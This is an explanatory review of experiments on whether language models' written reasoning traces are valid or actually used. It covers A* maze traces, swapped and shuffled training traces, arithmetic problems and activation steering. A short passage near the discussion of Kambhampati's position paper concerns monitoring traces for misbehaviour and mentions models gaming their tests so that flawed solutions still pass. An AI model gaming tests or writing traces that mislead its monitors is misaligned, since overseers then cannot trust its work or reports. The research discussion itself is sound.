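$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to the cell and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the steps still to go. Here the estimate is the distance to the goal if there were no walls, $|x_n - x_{goal}| + |y_n - y_{goal}|$. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It puts the start on the open list, then works as follows:

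1. Move the open cell with the lowest $f$ to the closed list.
2. If that cell is the goal, stop and follow the route back to the start.
3. Otherwise, put its free neighbours on the open list, unless they are already on one of the lists with a route at least as short.
4. Go back to step 1.

Walls can only make a route longer, so $h$ is never too high, and this guarantees that A* finds a shortest path.

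Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, a study from Meta, turned these runs into text. The program prints a "create" line when it puts a cell on the open list and a "close" line when it moves one to the closed list. Each line gives the cell's coordinates, then $g$ and $h$. Their example is a maze of three by three cells, with the start at (0, 2), the goal at (1, 0) and a wall at (1, 2):

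| Line | Trace | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `create 0 2 c0 c3` | The start goes on the open list |
| 2 | `close 0 2 c0 c3` | A* explores the start |
| 3 | `create 0 1 c1 c2` | Its only free neighbour goes on the open list |
| 4 | `close 0 1 c1 c2` | A* explores that cell |
| 5 | `create 0 0 c2 c1` | One new neighbour goes on the open list |
| 6 | `create 1 1 c2 c1` | So does the other |
| 7 | `close 0 0 c2 c1` | Both have a score of 3, so A* can take either |
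| 8 | `create 1 0 c3 c0` | A* finds the goal |
| 9 | `close 1 0 c3 c0` | A* reaches the goal and stops |

The path is (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0).

Valmeekam and colleagues' validator replays a model's trace line by line, keeping its own open and closed lists. It rejects a trace that creates a wall cell or a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, never closes the goal, or doesn't match the path the model then gives. The first version of the paper also lists a check that no other open cell has a lower score than the one being closed, but the later breakdown of errors has no category for it. A separate check accepts any path that reaches the goal without crossing a wall, even if it isn't the shortest.

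Suppose a model writes line 6 as `create 1 2 c2 c2`. That cell is a wall, so the validator stops there and counts the whole trace as invalid. But the search never returns to that cell, so lines 7 to 9 and the path are still correct.

### Two models and five kinds of maze

The models use the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, with a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, which leaves about 380 million parameters. They started from random values, so they had never seen ordinary language. Each trained on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, with the A* trace and the path for each maze. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 new mazes of each of five types:

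| Type | How the program builds it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Random walks with their loops erased | One route between any two cells, no bias in layout |
| Kruskal | Removes random walls between unconnected regions | One route, many short dead ends |
| Depth-first | Digs until it gets stuck, then backs up | One route, long corridors |
| Drunkard's walk | A random walk digs out the floor | Open caves with loops |
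| Searchformer-style | Turns 30% to 50% of cells into walls at random | Irregular, may contain loops |

One model was trained only on Wilson mazes and the other only on Searchformer-style mazes, named after Lehnert and colleagues' model. For each model, the four maze types it was not trained on were out of distribution.

### Correct paths with invalid traces

The model trained on Wilson mazes solved 79.9% of 1,000 new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of those solutions had valid traces. It therefore gave a correct path after an invalid trace in about 18 mazes. Correct solutions nearly always had valid traces on the type of maze the model was trained on, although Valmeekam and colleagues describe a "pronounced lack of correlation" between the two.

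Correct paths had invalid traces more often in other tests. In a separate test of length, the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 87.9% to 51.8% on the longest mazes. In the first version of the study, a model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes solved only about 25 of the 1,000 drunkard's-walk mazes, and just one of those solutions had a valid trace. Unfamiliarity can't be the only cause, though, because the Searchformer-trained model's traces were valid in 81.1% of its correct solutions on the type of maze it was trained on, a lower share than on any of the four unfamiliar types.

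The validator's strictness explains part of this. If a trace has 1,000 lines, each with the same small chance of an error, a validity rate of 97.7% means about one error in 43,000 lines. If the longest mazes needed 4,000 lines, a rate of 51.8% would mean about one error in 6,000. With a constant error rate, validity would fall from 87.9% to 51.8% if the traces became five times as long. Many of the invalid traces may be nearly perfect searches with one harmless error, like the wall cell in the small example.

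A breakdown of first errors, covering correct and incorrect paths on all five types, shows that this isn't true of all of them. The Wilson-trained model wrote a fully valid trace in 42.6% of its responses. In 35.8%, the validator couldn't parse the trace. In another 8.2%, the search broke no rules, but the path didn't match it. Valmeekam and colleagues interpret these mismatches as a lack of faithfulness. If the model simply copied the path from its trace, only copying errors should produce them.

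Such small models can write very accurate traces. Lehnert and colleagues found that theirs reproduced A* logs thousands of tokens long without a single wrong token for more than 90% of test mazes. A model can't do that without using the layout of the particular maze, so these traces do carry information about the problem. This doesn't show whether the model needs that information to find the path.

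### Traces from the wrong maze

To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces in the training data. Each maze kept its correct path but got the A* trace of another maze, with a different start, goal and walls. The models learned to produce mismatched traces too, and none of their traces was valid. Most went wrong by closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, typically because the search began somewhere other than the real start. In most of the others, the first error was moving into a wall, and the validator couldn't parse the rest.

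The Wilson-trained model with swapped traces solved 83.3% of Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% for the one with correct traces. A model trained on mazes and paths alone solved 10.0%. For the Searchformer-trained models, the difference was much larger:

| Test mazes | Solved after training on correct traces | Share of those with a valid trace | Solved after training on swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
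| Wilson | 40.8% | 89.0% | 45.8% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% | 93.0% | 51.0% |
| Depth-first | 19.9% | 85.4% | 29.0% |
| Drunkard's walk | 62.1% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Searchformer-style | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% |

The 3.4-point gap on Wilson mazes is probably not meaningful, since retraining a model from different random starting values changed some scores by more than eight points. The gaps in the last two rows are real, because they stayed above 20 points in the retrained models and changed little when the traces were shuffled differently.

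The 10.0% for training without traces is harder to interpret. In the first version of the study, which used a tenth as many training mazes, a model trained without traces solved 35.1% of Wilson mazes, compared with 50.1% for correct traces and 51.6% for swapped traces. More data shouldn't make a model worse, so the later figure may partly reflect how well the training settings suited that model. In both versions, training on swapped traces worked clearly better than training without traces.

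### How could an irrelevant trace help?

The trace may give the model more computation before it answers. The network processes thousands of tokens between the maze and the answer, and it could use its activations at each one to work on the real maze while the text describes another. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which models did almost as well with repeated filler tokens as with written steps, on a task whose parts a model can do in parallel. Filler didn't replace written steps when each step depended on the one before, which makes sense, because filler can't store an intermediate result for the model to read later.

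Swapped traces may also help during training. Each is a legal search of some maze, and each "create" line names a neighbour of the cell the search has just closed. A model that learns to predict these lines gets much more practice at identifying adjacent cells and tracking how coordinates change between steps than one trained only on final paths. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that swapped traces keep some general information about the domain.

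Their test of a larger, pre-trained model helps distinguish between these explanations. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has about 20 times as many parameters as their own models, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the traces written as English sentences.

| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
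| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The researchers see this as preliminary support for their findings, because the model with swapped traces did far better than the one without fine-tuning. The fairer comparison is with the model trained only on paths, which did at least as well as the swapped-trace model on all three maze types. If irrelevant tokens gave the model useful room to compute, they should have helped on the depth-first mazes, where correct traces helped a lot. The result fits the training explanation better, since a pre-trained model probably needs less practice with coordinates. But it comes from a single set of runs, and correct traces didn't help on the drunkard's-walk mazes, where only about a third of the correct solutions had valid traces.

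Other evidence from pre-trained models counts against the idea that any extra tokens help. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, gave models a short or a long version of the same reasoning, with every number hidden, and had them finish the problem. The longer wording helped somewhat, but meaningless filler of the same length produced none of that gain. However, those models had not been trained to use filler, while the maze models trained on swapped traces from the start.

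Accuracy was high when the training traces were all correct or all swapped, but lower when the two were mixed. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, suggest that accuracy may depend on a consistent pattern in the training data rather than on what the traces mean.

The figures for the mixed models suggest, however, that traces for the right maze led to correct paths more often than irrelevant traces did. A model trained on 50,000 mazes with half the traces swapped solved 61.8% of Wilson mazes, and 81.2% of those solutions had valid traces, so about 50% of all its responses combined a valid trace with a correct path. If the model wrote traces for the right maze about half the time, as in its training data, nearly all of those traces led to a correct path, compared with only about 23% of the irrelevant ones.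 The same rough estimate gives 73% for relevant traces and 39% for irrelevant ones when a quarter of the traces were swapped, and 73% and 56% when three quarters were.

So a model trained on enough correct traces seems to rely on them, and does worse when it writes an irrelevant one. A model trained only on irrelevant traces has to find the path some other way, and it can learn to do so from 500,000 mazes. On this reading, the swap experiment shows that a model can solve these mazes without a meaningful trace, but a model trained on meaningful traces may still use them.

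### Reinforcement learning and validity

All these models learned by imitation, whereas reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning. Valmeekam and colleagues added a reinforcement learning stage with the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1 and 16 responses per maze. As in R1's training, the reward depended on the final answer, not the trace.

The Searchformer-trained model solved more mazes afterwards, but the share of its correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4% on the type of maze it was trained on. For the Wilson-trained model, the share of responses with a fully valid trace rose slightly across all five maze types, from 42.6% to 47.8%.

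The same thing happened with the mixed models. When a quarter of the training traces had been swapped, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 64.7% to 82.5% and validity among correct solutions from 84.9% to 91.9%. When three quarters had been swapped, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 91.2%, but validity fell from 30.3% to 13.2%. This is to be expected when the reward ignores the trace, because training strengthens whatever kind of trace happens to come before correct answers, and validity can rise or fall as a side effect.

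The Searchformer-trained model produced fewer traces that were impossible to parse, but the share of traces whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list more than doubled, from 18.0% to 40.2%. The model may have drifted into writing irrelevant searches, or it may have learned to leave out "create" lines it didn't need. The validator records only the first error in each trace, so its figures can't show which happened. Either way, a person who read the trace as an A* search would be misled more often than before.

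### The case against calling the tokens thoughts

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati and colleagues, who include several of the maze researchers, argue against calling these tokens "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that traces improve accuracy and can sometimes make sense to a reader, but they argue that traces don't have to make sense, so a reader can't rely on them.

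The maze results are their main evidence. Models can benefit from traces that have nothing to do with the problem, models trained only on correct traces still write invalid ones, and reinforcement learning on final answers gives no reason to expect the traces to improve. They also report a related experiment on ordinary questions, in which models trained on correct answers with incorrect traces did better than models trained on correct traces.

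Kambhampati and colleagues also think that describing traces in human terms does harm. In one of their studies, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept it if they also saw a trace or a summary of one, whether or not the answer was right. In another, DeepSeek-R1's long traces were the best for training smaller models, but people rated them the hardest to follow. They conclude that a trace that helps a model differs from an explanation that helps a person, and that making one look like the other leads to misplaced trust.

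Their alternative is to treat the trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, a model might learn to produce some text $PA$ that makes success more likely:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid T + PA) > P(\text{correct} \mid T)$$

$PA$ could be a proof, a jumble of words or a string of dots. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compared the process to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. In this account, the model is doing "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning, rather than working through steps, and the extra tokens help it find the right material. The inequality doesn't support this account over others, because it requires only that the trace be useful, and a sequence of sound steps would satisfy it too.

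DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment" in a trace of R1, and other researchers have catalogued passages that look like checking, backtracking or a debate between several voices. In their position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues reply that such studies are often qualitative and don't connect the passages to the answer. They argue that models learn from human writing, so they will imitate the way people write when they think. When R1 writes "aha", it only adds a token to its context, whereas a person's "aha" marks a sudden change of mind.

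That last point is weaker than it looks, because the network computed something before it produced the word, and this could have included detecting a mistake. We can't tell from the text alone whether it did, which is a reason to look inside the model. The paper explicitly allows for research into how the tokens help the model.

Safety researchers hold another opposing view. They want companies to keep traces readable so that people can monitor them for misbehaviour. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that these researchers also call the link between trace and answer fragile, and recommend checking the solution instead, with a separate program if possible. That works for mazes, where a program can check any path, but it works less well if the worry is that a model has gamed its tests, because its solution will then pass them. A monitor that sometimes catches this in the trace is still worth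 having, even if a clean trace doesn't prove that the model behaved well.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the argument. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," Bubeck told Quanta, and pointed to the reasoning OpenAI published for one of its mathematical proofs. That text was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders can't use it to decide the question.

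### From small maze models to reasoning models

The maze models differ from large reasoning models in ways that limit what we can conclude from them. They were trained only on mazes, and the experimenters chose the form of their traces. A model trained on swapped traces writes about the wrong maze because its training data contained nothing else. A large reasoning model starts from a base model trained on millions of explanations in which the steps do lead to the conclusion, and reinforcement learning then favours traces that come before correct answers. This may well preserve some of the connection between steps and conclusion, although the Searchformer-trained model shows that it doesn't have to. All the researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that findings from smaller models may not hold for the newest ones.

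There is also direct evidence that some models use what they write. In Dai and Fan's experiment with swapped objects, Gemma 4 26B nearly always recovered from tampering by rereading its trace. We would not expect it to recover the right answer if it needed only some text to trigger recall.

The experiments therefore support Kambhampati and colleagues' modest claim that a correct answer after a convincing trace doesn't prove that the trace is valid or that the model used it. They don't support the stronger advice to stop looking for meaning in traces, because the mixed models' results suggest that a model can come to depend on the content of its traces when that content is reliable.

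Mazes may also be unusually easy to solve without a meaningful trace. When Puduppully and colleagues repeated the swap with arithmetic problems, the models with swapped traces failed on longer problems. They suggest this is because a new type of maze only rearranges the walls of a grid of the same size, while a longer arithmetic problem needs more steps that build on one another.

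## Models trained on checkable arithmetic problems

In September 2026, Puduppully and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the maze study, ran their arithmetic experiments on iGSM, a program that writes school-style word problems. iGSM records how the quantities in each problem depend on one another, so a second program can check every step of a solution. Ye, Xu and colleagues introduced iGSM in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) and used it to argue that small language models learn to reason and plan. Puduppully and colleagues tested how much of that an observer could conclude from the written solutions alone.

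### A problem about manatees

One iGSM problem contains four facts and a question, in random order:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the small intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- How many organs does a salt marsh have?

The calculation is well defined, even though the biology is nonsense. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. This keeps the numbers small, so the difficulty lies in working out which quantities depend on which others.

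| Quantity | Letter | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | A | 3 + w = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q | A = 21 |
| Organs per manatee | m | Q + w = 39, which becomes 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | z | A × m = 336, which becomes 14 |

The solver has to ignore the walruses. It also has to work out the last two quantities without being told how, from the fact that ilea and salivary glands are organs. The problem counts as five operations, one for each step. Its dependency graph has an arrow from each quantity to every quantity that uses it. A valid trace has to pass four checks:

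1. Each step uses only letters that earlier steps have defined.
2. Each step uses exactly the inputs in the dependency graph.
3. The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
4. The last step defines the quantity in the question.

Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the third check. Calculating the organs per manatee as A + w instead of Q + w would fail the second, even though A and Q are both 21. The checker tests less strictly how a step combines its inputs. One trace with a wrong answer passed even though it had multiplied the number of lizards by the bones per crocodile and the number of crocodiles by the bones per lizard.

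### Correct answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. They then tested each model on 4,096 new problems at each of several levels, up to 23 operations. They trained the main model only on valid traces with no unnecessary steps.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with valid traces | Share of correct answers with invalid traces |
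|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

On problems with 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with invalid traces. Just over half of these traces were well formed and had correct arithmetic, so a reader would have found the error only by comparing the trace with the problem's dependencies, as the checker did. Nearly all the others contained something the checker couldn't parse, such as a capital U where the model had defined a lowercase u.

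The answers mostly stayed correct by luck. In 377 of the 750 traces, the error was using the wrong input in a step. In 234 of those, the mistake didn't change the value, usually because the wrong input happened to equal the right one. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Zeros are common in iGSM because anything multiplied by zero is also zero, and about 15% of all problems have the answer 0. In these cases, the model could have calculated its answer from the steps it wrote, including the mistakes, so an invalid trace is not evidence that the answer came from somewhere else.

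In tests by Puduppully and colleagues, invalid traces rose from 1% of all traces on problems with 15 operations to 58% at 23. About 32% of invalid traces ended in a correct answer at both 20 and 23 operations, and valid traces still led to the correct answer 94% of the time at the hardest level. Puduppully and colleagues describe answers and traces as decoupling on harder problems, but their counts suggest a simpler explanation, that the model made more mistakes as the problems got harder.

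The 31.6% also depends on how accurate the model is. Ye and colleagues used the same training recipe and reported that 76.8% of their model's solutions at 23 operations had both a correct answer and valid steps, compared with 39.7% for Puduppully and colleagues' model. So at most 23% of the correct answers from Ye and colleagues' model could have had invalid traces, and the share would have been about 9% if a third of its flawed traces had also ended in the right answer. Puduppully and colleagues couldn't reproduce the earlier accuracy, even with twice as much training.

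The result still matters to anyone who wants to use the steps as well as the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* gives the example of an agent using software tools, where one wrong intermediate step can cause trouble later even if the final answer is right. Puduppully and colleagues say their conditions were unusually favourable, since the model learned only from valid examples and had no incentive to hide anything. But they also say that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that they didn't measure faithfulness. They warn against applying the figures directly to the largest models.

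In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models of 100 million parameters on similar problems, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers. The models made fewer errors in the structure of their solutions, and their score on problems longer than any in training rose by 4 to 5%. The score counts a correct answer only if the steps are also correct, so part of the gain may come from better traces rather than more correct answers.

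### Swapped and shuffled traces

Puduppully and colleagues then trained models on damaged traces. For the swapped version, they paired each problem with the trace of an unrelated one, as in the maze experiments. For the shuffled versions, they took the first 10%, 30% or 50% of the sentences in each trace and randomly reordered all the tokens in them. Because they selected whole sentences, the shuffled share of the tokens was 21%, 29% and 45%. None of the resulting models wrote a valid trace.

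| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None (answer only) | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

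Most of the problems in the first column are short, which helps explain the swapped model's 82%. The model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, 57% of those with nine and 20% of those with 15. On longer problems, it did about as well as a program that always answers 0. Swapping in a trace of the right length made almost no difference.

A model that wrote no trace did slightly better than the swapped model, so the irrelevant text didn't help. Two of the swapped model's printed traces suggest why. One is for a problem about sharks and the other for a problem about newts, but both are the same three sentences about canned peas and canned broth, apart from a few letters. Text that hardly changes between problems can't store the results for each one.

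Shuffling the first 10% of each trace did not hurt performance. This is not very surprising, because the shuffle scrambles only the first sentence or two of most traces, and a solution usually starts with numbers copied from the problem. The rest of the trace, which contains most of the calculation, stays readable.

The scrambled part can also contain intermediate results. In one trace from the model trained with 30% shuffling, the first readable sentence depended on the number of supermarkets on Wall Street, which is 22 + 14, or 13 modulo 23. The scrambled text before it contained the tokens 22, 14 and 13, and the model then used 13 correctly. In another trace, the model took the wrong number from the scrambled text and got the wrong answer. These are only two examples, but they suggest that the scrambled text serves as working notes that the model can use but a reader would struggle to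 follow.

With 30% shuffled, accuracy at 23 operations fell from 58.0% to 27.8%, far more than the ten-point difference between two runs of the original recipe. But at 15 operations, this model solved three times as many problems as the one without a trace. A trace can therefore help even when it is invalid, as long as enough of its content relates to the problem.

### Why the mazes came out differently

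Training on swapped traces gave no advantage in arithmetic, although in the mazes the small model trained on them did far better than the one trained without traces.

Puduppully and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra steps that longer arithmetic problems need. In the manatee problem, the five quantities form a single chain, each depending on the one before it. A network with 12 layers can do only a limited number of such steps before it has to write something down. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve, if it writes T intermediate steps. Without written steps, it can solve only a much smaller class of problems. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque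 Serial Depth*, also expect written reasoning to be necessary when a task needs a lot of sequential computation.

An irrelevant trace can't hold intermediate results, and neither can the filler tokens in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau et al., 2024). The swapped model's accuracy was nearly perfect up to four operations and then fell steadily, which is consistent with this explanation.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) classes both evaluating arithmetic expressions and deciding whether two points in a graph are connected as parallelizable, so it is too simple to call mazes parallel and arithmetic serial. In its experiments, a model that runs its layers repeatedly without writing anything reached over 95% accuracy on each task with four rounds. iGSM problems may be more serial than ordinary expressions because they reuse results, as the manatee problem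 does with A. But theorems about which problems are parallelizable describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they can't predict whether a 12-layer model will fail at five operations or 50.

The experiments also differed in ways unrelated to serial computation. A maze model writes its answer as a path, one cell at a time, so it can do some of the computation while it answers, whereas an iGSM answer is a single number, which a model with no useful trace has to compute before answering.

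The arithmetic models also trained on far more problems, about 51 million, each generated during training, while the maze models went through the same 500,000 mazes a few times. If swapped traces help mainly as extra training, as the maze results for Qwen3-8B suggested, they should help most when the model has little other training.

The maze study also has no test comparable to the one on longer arithmetic problems. On longer searches, Valmeekam and colleagues tested only a model trained on correct traces, and its accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%. A model trained on swapped traces might have done even worse. The difference between the maze and arithmetic results could therefore be partly because the maze comparison used new layouts while the arithmetic comparison used longer problems.

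### Short solutions as evidence of planning

Ye and colleagues argued that their models plan. The models wrote almost no unnecessary steps, even on problems longer than those in training, so they seemed to work out which quantities they needed before writing a solution. Memorization couldn't explain this, since the harder version of iGSM has at least 90 trillion solution patterns.

But the training solutions contained no unnecessary steps either. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not. On 15-operation problems, only 40% of its traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. Even the 40% is little sign that the model selected necessary steps, because 38% of the problems contained no unnecessary quantities.

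A third model complicates this. Only 10% of its training traces were deliberately kept short. If it had simply reproduced the mix of traces in its training data, about 44% of its traces on 15-operation problems would have had no unnecessary steps, but 74% had none. This may be because the model always took the most probable next token during testing. Needed quantities appear in both kinds of training trace, so they are the more probable choice at each step.

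A second reason for doubt was that every training problem asks about the final quantity, the one that nothing else depends on. A model could therefore write a short solution by following the chain to the end, without using the question to decide what to include. To test whether models use the question this way, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. In the manatee problem, they might ask for the number of salivary glands, which makes both organ totals unnecessary.

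On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with many more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. The model tended to follow the chain to the original question, which supplied 89% to 97% of the extra quantities in its solutions but only 18% to 28% of the unneeded quantities available.

Puduppully and colleagues conclude that short solutions in iGSM result from how the questions are posed, which is a stronger claim than the figures support. More than 90% of the correct solutions to the new questions still had no unnecessary steps. A model that ignored the question and followed the old chain to its end would have added such steps to most of its solutions. The model seems to use the question most of the time and otherwise follow the familiar chain.

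Ye and colleagues also found evidence of a plan in the model's activations. They trained a small classifier to read the activations just before the model began its solution and predict which quantities the solution would need. On problems with 15 operations, the classifier was right 99.8% of the time, and when they asked a different question about the same text, it was still right 93% of the time. When the model wrote an unneeded quantity, the classifier had usually marked it as needed beforehand. This link between the activations and later mistakes is better evidence of a plan than short solutions are, but it is still a correlation. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the solution changes.

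## What happens inside a model working on renamed BlocksWorld

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (February 2026), Dmitrii Kharlapenko and colleagues tested whether a much larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, uses the information in its activations. They gave it Mystery BlocksWorld, which replaces the usual names with unrelated words, and measured how its internal representation of each action changed over the trace. Then they altered those representations while the model was running.

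### Fifteen sets of names

The experiment used 300 four-block puzzles and added 14 new sets of names to the original Mystery names. The table compares plain BlocksWorld with the original renaming. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct have no reasoning training, but they were prompted to write out their steps.

| Model | Solved, plain names | Average tokens | Solved, first renaming | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
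| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 556 | 18% | 3,837 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38% | 353 | 0% | 1,479 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81% | 2,387 | 8% | 8,500 |
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 48% | 1,162 | 19% | 9,200 |
| QwQ-32B | 96% | 3,633 | 35% | 16,186 |

QwQ-32B did best on both versions, but renaming still cost it nearly two thirds of its accuracy, and its traces became more than four times as long. (Elsewhere the paper gives 33% for the same renaming.)

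QwQ-32B's accuracy depended heavily on the names given to the four actions. It solved 48% of the puzzles when they were "whisper", "banish", "entangle" and "unmask", but only 5% when they were "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune". It solved 7% with a set in which "release" meant picking a block up and "grasp" meant putting it down. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that words that belong together are harder to separate from their usual meanings. That probably explains some of the worst results, but the model solved 27% with a set of cooking terms, slightly above average. It solved only 29% with invented words such as "flixate" and "grample", which have no usual meaning to interfere. So the difficulty seems to come mostly from losing the helpful names, and less from the misleading new ones.

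One set used random strings, and QwQ-32B solved 65% of those puzzles with traces of only about 2,000 tokens. In those traces, the model identified the task as BlocksWorld and translated each string back. The researchers suspect that some version of this test was in the training data, so they left the set out of their analysis of representations. They kept the other 14 sets because they saw no such recognition in the traces. Keeping them is reasonable, but it assumes that the model would have written down what it recognized.

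### Reading an action's meaning from the activations

QwQ-32B passes every token through a stack of more than 60 layers. The token's activations after each layer form a vector, an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and words that play similar roles tend to have arrows that point in similar directions. The researchers therefore asked whether the arrow for "attack" comes to point the same way as the arrows for "illuminate" and "swim", which mean "pick up" in two of the other renamings. They worked as follows:

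1. Every 200 tokens, they collected the recent mentions of each action from a batch of traces.
2. They averaged the activations over those mentions, separately for each layer.
3. They subtracted the average of all four actions, which leaves what distinguishes one action from the other three.
4. They compared the result with the vectors for the same action under other names.

If $r_a$ is the average vector for action $a$, the third step is

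$$\tilde{r}_a = r_a - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{a'} r_{a'}$$

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

Early in a trace, the vectors for the same action under different names had little in common. Their similarity grew as the trace went on and levelled off at around 7,000 tokens. By then, vectors in the deeper layers were grouped by what the action does, whatever its name. The text typically also turned from examining single actions to building sequences of them at this point, so the trace and the activations changed at roughly the same time.

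The same thing happened when the actions kept their ordinary names. At the start of a plain BlocksWorld trace, the vectors for actions like "pick up" had almost no similarity to the shared vectors from the renamed puzzles, but they became more similar as the trace went on. The model therefore seems to build a representation of what an action does in this puzzle even when the ordinary word already describes it.

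Kharlapenko and colleagues also found that the vectors for different actions became less alike, which they take as a sign that the model actively tells the actions apart. But much of the drop in similarity follows from the third step. The four adjusted vectors add up to zero, so when "attack" moves closer to the shared vector for picking up, its similarity to the other three shared vectors almost has to fall.

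Nor is convergence enough to solve the puzzle. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B showed the same pattern and solved only 8% of the puzzles under the first renaming.

The researchers then gave QwQ-32B's traces to its base model, the version before reasoning training. As the base model read them, its representations converged in much the same way, but slightly more slowly. On its own, it wrote about 1,400 tokens per puzzle and solved none of them. So the ability to adapt was there before reasoning training, which seems to have taught the model to write the long text that causes the adaptation.

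### Changing the activations

The convergence could be a side effect of reading thousands of tokens about the same four words. To test whether it helps, the researchers used steering, which means changing the activations during a run and observing what the model does differently. They took vectors from the 7,000-token point of 40 solved puzzles and mixed them into the activations for the same actions much earlier in new traces, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500:

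$$h' = \tfrac{2}{3}\,h + \tfrac{1}{3}\,v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation vector and $v$ is the late one. They rescaled the result to the length of $h$, so only the direction changed. If the late vectors contain something useful about the puzzle, the model should benefit from having it earlier.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with standard errors, averaged over 14 renamings with about 100 puzzles each.

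| Layer | Vectors from the same renaming | Vectors averaged over all renamings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.6 ± 0.8 | +1.8 ± 1.0 |
| 30 | +0.6 ± 1.3 | +1.4 ± 1.2 |
| 40 | +0.6 ± 0.9 | +1.4 ± 0.6 |
| 50 | +0.4 ± 1.0 | +0.9 ± 0.6 |

The largest gain is about 25 more solved puzzles out of 1,400, from a baseline of about a quarter solved. Three of the eight results are statistically significant by the usual test, but none would be after a strict correction for running eight tests. All eight are positive, which is mildly encouraging, although they come from the same puzzles and so aren't independent. The paper's overview also shows accuracy rising from 33% to 43%, but this is for a single renaming at whichever layer worked best, and the best of several noisy results will often look like an improvement by chance.

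In control experiments, random vectors also improved accuracy in the first ten layers. The researchers suggest that the noise weakened the words' misleading meanings, which would fit the poor results with some of the names. At layer 20, random vectors didn't help (−0.4 points). In a smaller test, the researchers gave each action the late vector of a different action. This lowered accuracy in the middle layers, as expected if the vectors carry meaning, but from layer 30 on it helped about as much as the right vectors did. The gains in the later layers therefore aren't good evidence that the model needed the right meaning for each action.

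Two other tests changed the activations between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. In one, the researchers replaced the model's own vector for each action with its average over all renamings. Accuracy was higher than when they assigned the averaged vectors to the wrong actions, so the shared representation can partly replace the specific one. However, accuracy stayed reasonable even when all the actions had the same vector, so the model must also have been getting their meanings from somewhere else. In the other test, the researchers subtracted the adapted vectors. With the better of two choices of layers, this lowered accuracy by 2.9 points (± 1.1) more than subtracting mismatched vectors did.

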